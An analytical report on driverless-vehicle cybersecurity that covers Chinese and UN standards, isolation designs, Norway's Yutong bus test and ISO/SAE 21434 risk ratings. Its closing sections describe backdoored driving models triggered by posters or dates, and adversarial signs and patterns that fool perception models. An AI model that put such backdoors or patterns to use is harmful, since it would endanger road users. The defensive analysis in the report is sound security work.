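The ifeng column describes a rule that would directly address the problem in Wuhan. According to the column, the draft submitted for approval, completed on 16 June 2026, requires an automated driving system to choose a reasonable response on board when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, which is consistent with the column. Global Times (2026), relaying the industry ministry's description, adds that the standard sets out when a system must begin a minimal-risk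 strategy and how it must carry it out. Neither TechNode nor Global Times mentions a lost connection, so the claim that the standard requires safe local control is based only on the column's account of a draft.

Published descriptions are more specific about where a car has to stop. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that a February 2026 draft required a level 3 car to move out of the way of traffic and stop if its driver did not respond. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the final standard, the car must be able to change lanes and aim for a safe stop at the roadside, though it may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A lost connection does not seem to be such a failure, because the car's sensors and steering still work. But the rule covers cars with a driver on board who has failed to take over, and the Wuhan taxis had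 no driver.

Baidu should know the standard well, since one of its Apollo companies helped to draft it, along with 18 vehicle manufacturers.

The United Nations adopted its own rules in June 2026: a global technical regulation and a regulation for approving vehicles, No. 185. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force that summer. A formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

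These rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on a maker's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service. Auditors must examine the safety management over the system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026). If a system has no human to fall back on, or that person does not respond, it must bring the car to what the UN text calls a mitigated risk condition. A maker would presumably have to explain in its safety case how a car does this without a connection, but the rules leave the method largely to the maker.

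The first version gives little detail on remote assistance. The draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN working group later listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the original text does not address. A proposed guidance note describes remote intervention as support for tactical decisions while the system does all the driving, and describes the area as still developing. The group's planned amendments may not reach final draft until January 2029.

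Reporting rules have a gap that matters for both outages. In *ADS* (2026), SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation, interprets the UN text as requiring a report when a car fails to reach its safe stopped state, but not when it reaches that state in an unsafe place. On this reading, the requirement might not oblige a maker to report a car that makes a controlled stop in the middle lane of a ring road.

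Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, go further. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an immobilised driverless car must make a minimal-risk response, and the operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each car also needs its own remote safety officer by default, although the authorities can allow one officer for up to three cars. An operator could hardly follow these rules with strictly isolated cars, because remote officers could not supervise them and depot staff would not know when one had stopped.

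## Partial isolation and the rating of the remaining risk

Under rules like Shanghai's, an operator needs some connection to its driverless cars. It can still limit which outside messages reach the driving computer and when, and decide what the car does if they stop. Several designs between full isolation and constant connection do this, and a vehicle can combine them.

### What each design lets through

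The most familiar design puts a gateway between the connected units and the driving computer. Suppose a robotaxi passenger changes the destination on a phone. The operator's server sends the request to the car's cellular unit, which forwards it to the gateway. The gateway's list of permitted messages includes destination changes, so it passes the request to the driving computer, which plans another route. If an intruder takes over the cellular unit and sends a steering command, the gateway discards it because the list does not permit steering commands from the connected units. The intruder could still send a false destination in the correct format, unless the driving computer checks for a signature from the operator's server.

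Sghaier and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for leaving out attacks that begin in a less trusted part of the car, such as the entertainment system, and spread to safety functions such as collision avoidance. A separate gateway can block that spread, but a car that runs entertainment and driving on one computer relies on software alone to stop it.

An operator that only needs data from the car can use a one-way link. Some industrial sites use data diodes, in which one side has a light source and the other has only a light detector. In a car, the driving computer could send a record of a brake fault through the light source, and the cellular unit on the other side would forward it to the operator. An intruder in the cellular unit could not send commands back through the link, because that side has no light source.

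The driving computer also cannot receive a confirmation, so it has to send each record several times. If 5% of copies fail to arrive and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three copies of a record is

$$0.05^3\approx 0.01\%.$$

A one-way link cannot deliver updates or remote help. It also does not protect the data after they leave the driving computer. An intruder in the cellular unit could read recordings of how the car responded to an altered sign, which would be useful to whoever altered the sign.

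A vehicle that connects only at a depot can also receive updates. In the evening, a technician connects a cable and loads a new map, and the driving computer checks its signature and version before installing it. An attacker who sends a command during the day gets no response because nothing on board is listening for commands. A malicious file on the depot computer is more likely to get onto the vehicle, since only the signature check can stop it.

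Some bus fleets already update their software this way. Singapore's acting transport minister told parliament in January 2026 that authorised staff must be on site and use a wired connection to update public buses, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute. In Britain, the dealer for the Chinese bus maker Yutong introduced in-person updates in 2025, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). But the British buses are not isolated, because operators can log in remotely to heat or cool the cabin before a trip.

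An operator can also accept updates by radio but hold them on its own server before release. When the maker sends a correction to the battery software, the operator's staff compare it with the maker's description, try it on one vehicle and release it to the others. A command to switch off the batteries would arrive by the same path, and staff could block it before any vehicle received it. They would find it much harder to recognise a driving model with a backdoor. Holding updates also leaves known flaws uncorrected for longer.

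None of these designs helps if a car stops in place when it loses contact, as the Wuhan taxis may have done. A driving computer that can finish the trip or pull over without a link treats remote messages as advice. If a remote worker suggests passing a parked lorry on the left, the computer checks that the lane is free before passing. If an attacker sends the same suggestion while a cyclist is in that lane, the computer rejects it. If the attacker jams the link, the car drives on or parks at the roadside.

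### The Ruter test

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus, made the best-documented attempt to apply partial isolation to a fleet. In the summer of 2025 it tested two electric buses in a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked external signals. According to Bus-News, Tor Indstøy of the telecommunications company Telenor and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway supported the test. They had previously examined Indstøy's electric car, a Chinese NIO, in the Lion Cage project.

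The test examined whether a supplier could stop a bus remotely and whether a bus's cameras could serve as part of a surveillance network. It covered two buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL. The table combines the findings in Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* with those in *Lion Cage*, a set of presentation slides by Indstøy and Tjomsland.

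| | VDL, 2022 model | Yutong, 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Receives software updates by radio | No | Yes |
| Supplier can reach battery and power control | No | Yes, over the mobile network |
| Supplier could in theory stop the bus | No | Yes |
| Exterior cameras online | No | No |
| Interior cameras online | Yes, to a partner company in Sweden | Yes, to a partner company in Sweden |

The Yutong bus connected through a Romanian SIM card. Its maker had direct access for updates and diagnostics, including to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that anyone had done so. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) that nobody could drive the buses remotely.

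Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose customers included Yutong. According to Ruter, the platform's provider has since dealt with them. The concern therefore extends beyond Yutong's own intentions, because an outsider who broke into such a platform might gain some of the maker's access.

Ruter's original claim that the buses' cameras had no internet connection and posed no risk of transmitting images seems to hold only for the exterior cameras. Indstøy and Tjomsland's slides show the interior cameras online in both buses. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, states that the cameras send images over the internet through a system added after manufacture, and that only the operators receive them.

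The Yutong bus was fairly easy to isolate because its systems were not closely integrated and had only one path to the outside. Ruter planned a firewall to keep control local, a delay on incoming signals so it could examine updates before they reached a bus, and stricter security requirements for future purchases. By June 2026, Ruter could monitor and delay the signals, was still developing firewalls, and planned to test more vehicles that year.

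An operator can delay an encrypted message without the maker's help, but it probably cannot tell a repair from a shutdown command unless the maker provides the contents or the operator tries the update on a spare bus. A trial can also miss a command that takes effect only on a later date. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, point out that makers encrypt their updates and treat the process as their own intellectual property. On the NIO car, Indstøy and Tjomsland found that 70% of the data packets were strongly encrypted and used an unknown protocol.

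The test examined who could reach the buses' software and cameras over a network. It did not attack any machine-learning model, so it provides no evidence about how a driving model would respond to an altered sign or a false lidar echo. Human drivers operate both buses, and Ruter compares the functions of current buses with those of a car from 2016.

Indstøy and Tjomsland expect isolation to become impossible as buses gain more driver assistance, because the cameras will be part of the same integrated system as the controls. "Impossible" may be too strong, since the cameras that a driving computer needs can work without the internet. But an operator would find it much harder to add a firewall later to a bus in which one computer handles the cameras, the controls and the internet connection.

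### Yutong's denial and the SIM card

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the unit with the mobile connection is not physically connected to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates require the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

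The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ruter claimed that Yutong could reach the battery and power control, not that it could steer or brake a bus. But a bus without power cannot drive, so Yutong's statement about propulsion contradicts Ruter's claim unless the company counts the power supply as a separate system. The approval procedure also does not show what the connection would allow if Yutong ignored it.

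An independent British investigation supports Ruter's main finding. According to RSIS, the investigation concluded in January 2026 that someone could technically disable the buses remotely, but found no evidence that anyone had. Neither inquiry shows that the risk is specific to Yutong. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, which largely takes the company's side, fairly objects that Ruter compared the Yutong with an older bus that could not receive radio updates rather than with a modern European one. The Danish operator Movia told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers had described the problem as common to all vehicles with such electronics.

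Accounts conflict on what happens when an operator removes the SIM card. Bus-News reported that removal cuts the connection immediately. Carscoops' *Norway’s Public Buses Have A Chinese Backdoor No One Knew About* stated that Ruter was removing the cards, whereas Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* stated that Ruter had decided against it because removal could harm other necessary systems. Yutong and its British dealer maintain that removal does not affect driving.

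Breivik and Tjomsland's article is the best evidence here because Tjomsland took part in the test. They write that nobody demonstrated removing the SIM card. The testers only suggested that an operator could disconnect the communication module that contains it. A trial of SIM removal was due in autumn 2026. They add that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals would remain, and that a maker could hide a second, electronic SIM in a chip.

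Operators in Finland have already disconnected some of their Yutong buses. In the MTV Uutiset article *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, Johanna Wallin of Helsinki's transport authority said that this disables remote diagnostics and may affect warranty repairs. No operator or authority has named any other specific loss. These losses are compatible with Yutong's claim about driving, but they would matter to a fleet that relies on the maker to diagnose faults.

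Norway's government has instead proposed letting public buyers depart from the requirement for zero-emission buses where security demands it, and giving them guidance on security in bus purchases, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The consultation runs until 19 November 2026. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that switching to diesel would not solve the problem, because software controls modern buses whatever fuel they use.

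### Rating a sign under ISO/SAE 21434

The vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires a maker to rate the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low. It lets the maker choose the rating method and describes three in an annex. The simplest is based only on how the attacker reaches the target.

| Access | What the attacker needs | Example | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
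| Network | A network link with no limit on distance | Cellular connection | High |
| Adjacent | A network link with limited reach | Bluetooth | Medium |
| Local | Direct access to the system, without a network | USB stick, memory card | Low |
| Physical | Physical access to the hardware | Opening the driving computer | Very low |

Under this method, isolation lowers an attack's rating considerably. If a break-in that was possible remotely now works only over Bluetooth, its rating falls from high to medium, and if the attacker has to open the car, it falls to very low.

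A roadside sign does not properly fit any of these categories. It needs no network, which rules out network and adjacent access, and the attacker never touches the vehicle, which rules out local and physical access. The same applies to a light beam aimed at a camera. An assessor who has to choose might pick "physical" because a sign is a physical object, or "adjacent" because the attacker must put it near the vehicle's route.

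The choice also matters in the second method, which borrows a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws:

$$E=8.22\,V\,C\,P\,U .$$

$V$ is 0.85 for network access, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.55 for local and 0.2 for physical. The other three factors describe the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to act. With these set as favourably as possible for the attacker, a sign scores 0.91 (very low feasibility) as a physical attack and 2.84 (medium) as an adjacent one.

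The third method adds up points for the attacker's effort, as in ud din and Ahmed's assessment of the slow bias. Suppose a competent person takes up to a month to design a sticker using a public model, then prints it. The time scores 4 points and the expertise 3. Knowledge, equipment and access score 0 because the model is public, the equipment is ordinary and anyone can reach the roadside at any hour. The total is 7, and any total below 14 counts as high feasibility.

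The assessor then combines feasibility with impact. One of the standard's example formulas is

$$R=1+I\,F ,$$

where the impact $I$ is 2 for severe harm, and $F$ is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 for very low, low, medium or high feasibility. If the sign could cause severe harm, its risk value on a scale of 1 to 5 depends heavily on the method.

| How the assessor treats the sign | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|
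| By access, as physical | Very low | 1 |
| By access, as adjacent | Medium | 4 |
| By effort, 7 points | High | 5 |

The effort method is the best of the three for signs and light beams, since the assessor does not have to invent a form of access. But it measures how hard an attack is to carry out and gives little indication of whether the attack will work. The sticker designed on a public model would probably fail against most cars. A pattern designed on a model copied from a driving computer would have a better chance, but it might take six months (17 points), an expert (6) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 27 gives it very low feasibility and a risk value of 1.

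The score would fall from 27 to 0 if the designer published the pattern, because anyone could then print it in a day with no expertise. An assessor should therefore rate designing a pattern and using it as separate steps, and revise the rating when a working pattern becomes public.

### What UN Regulation 155 asks of manufacturers

UN Regulation No. 155 makes this kind of assessment a condition of selling cars, buses and lorries in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which must cover development, production and the years vehicles spend on the road. The certificate lasts at most three years.

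For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then identify the critical parts, assess the risks (including those from suppliers), protect against them and test whether the protection works. It must also watch for attacks on vehicles in use, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet these requirements.

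The regulation does not require isolation or any other particular design. An isolated vehicle can comply, though its manufacturer would learn of attacks more slowly.

The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite positioning messages and a magnet that falsifies a gearbox sensor's reading. The magnet most closely resembles an altered sign, since in both cases a working sensor reports something misleading. The list does not mention patterns that deceive a trained model. A manufacturer still has to consider risks outside the list, but an approval authority has less to check the manufacturer's answer against.

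The cybersecurity regulation requires the manufacturer to test its measures and the authority to check a sample of them on a vehicle, so Indstøy and Tjomsland overstate their point when they describe approval as certifying a process without testing the result. Their criticism is stronger when the manufacturer itself is the possible threat. Yutong's dealer cites compliance with the regulation in reply to Ruter, but the regulation relies on the manufacturer to manage the risks. Breivik and Tjomsland write that the authorities drew up the requirements for buses when they took trust in suppliers for granted.

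### Does isolation limit scale?

Ruter worried less about one bus stopping than about hundreds stopping in a crisis. Isolation seems better at preventing that kind of attack than at protecting a single vehicle from someone nearby. The table lists the main types of attack as a test of this claim. "Connected" means constantly connected, and "either" means that isolation makes little or no difference.

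| Attack | Vehicle | Distance | Vehicles reached at once | Feedback to the attacker | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in over the mobile network | Connected | Any | Up to every vehicle with the flaw | Immediate, over the link | Until a repair, or longer if the attacker installs software |
| | Isolated | No route | None | None | None |
| Jamming of the operator's link | Connected | Radio range | All those in range that depend on the link | By watching | Until the jamming ends |
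| | Isolated | No route | None | None | None |
| Altered sign or road marking | Either | Beside or on the road | Those in view of it that have a suitable model | By watching | Until someone removes it |
| Light, laser or sound aimed at a sensor | Either | From contact to about 100 metres | Usually one | By watching | Until the equipment stops |
| Device on the internal wiring | Either | Contact, to install it | One | Through the device's own radio, if it has one | Until someone finds it |
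| Tampered update or model | Connected | Any | Most of the fleet within weeks | Possible over the link | Until the next good update |
| | Isolated | Through the maker, a workshop or a depot | Many, as each comes in for service | None until a vehicle returns | Until the next service |
| Pattern designed on a copied model | Connected | Beside the road | Those in view that run the same version | Unlimited on the copy | Often until the next update |
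| | Isolated | Beside the road | The same | Unlimited on the copy | Often until the next service |

The claim holds for the first two attacks. It also holds for signs, because the attacker has to work in each place separately. If he puts a sign in $k$ places, $n$ vehicles pass each one in a day, a share $s$ of them have the model he designed it for and the sign deceives a share $p$ of those, the number affected per day is

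$$k\,n\,s\,p .$$

As an invented example, if 10,000 vehicles pass a manipulated sign each day, 5% of them are vulnerable, and the attack succeeds on 10% of those, the sign affects 50 vehicles a day. Affecting 50,000 a day would take 1,000 signs on equally busy roads. An attacker who breaks in over the mobile network can reach 50,000 vehicles that share a flaw with little more effort than reaching 50. Still, the sign affects too many vehicles to count as an attack on a single car.

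Isolation prevents some attacks on individual vehicles. Someone in another country who wants to disable one politician's car cannot do it over a network if the car isn't connected to one. The attacker needs an accomplice near the car or access to something that will go into it. Isolation does little to stop an attacker who is already near the road.

A shared backdoor is the clearest exception to the limit that isolation places on the scale of an attack. Every vehicle with the corrupted model carries the backdoor, and isolation only slows its arrival. If the trigger is an object, someone usually still has to put it in front of each vehicle, which limits the attack much as it does with an altered sign. That limit disappears if the attacker chooses an object that many vehicles will see at about the same time, such as a poster from a national advertising campaign. An attacker who can also alter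 the software around the model can use a date as the trigger. Isolated vehicles still have clocks, so thousands could fail in the same minute without receiving any message.

Widely used models are the other exception. Once a pattern works against a popular model, its designer can publish it, and other people can print it wherever they live. Isolation cannot slow this spread because it requires no connection to the vehicles. The plastic heads that fool Tesla's cabin camera have already spread in roughly this way, through sellers and owners' videos.
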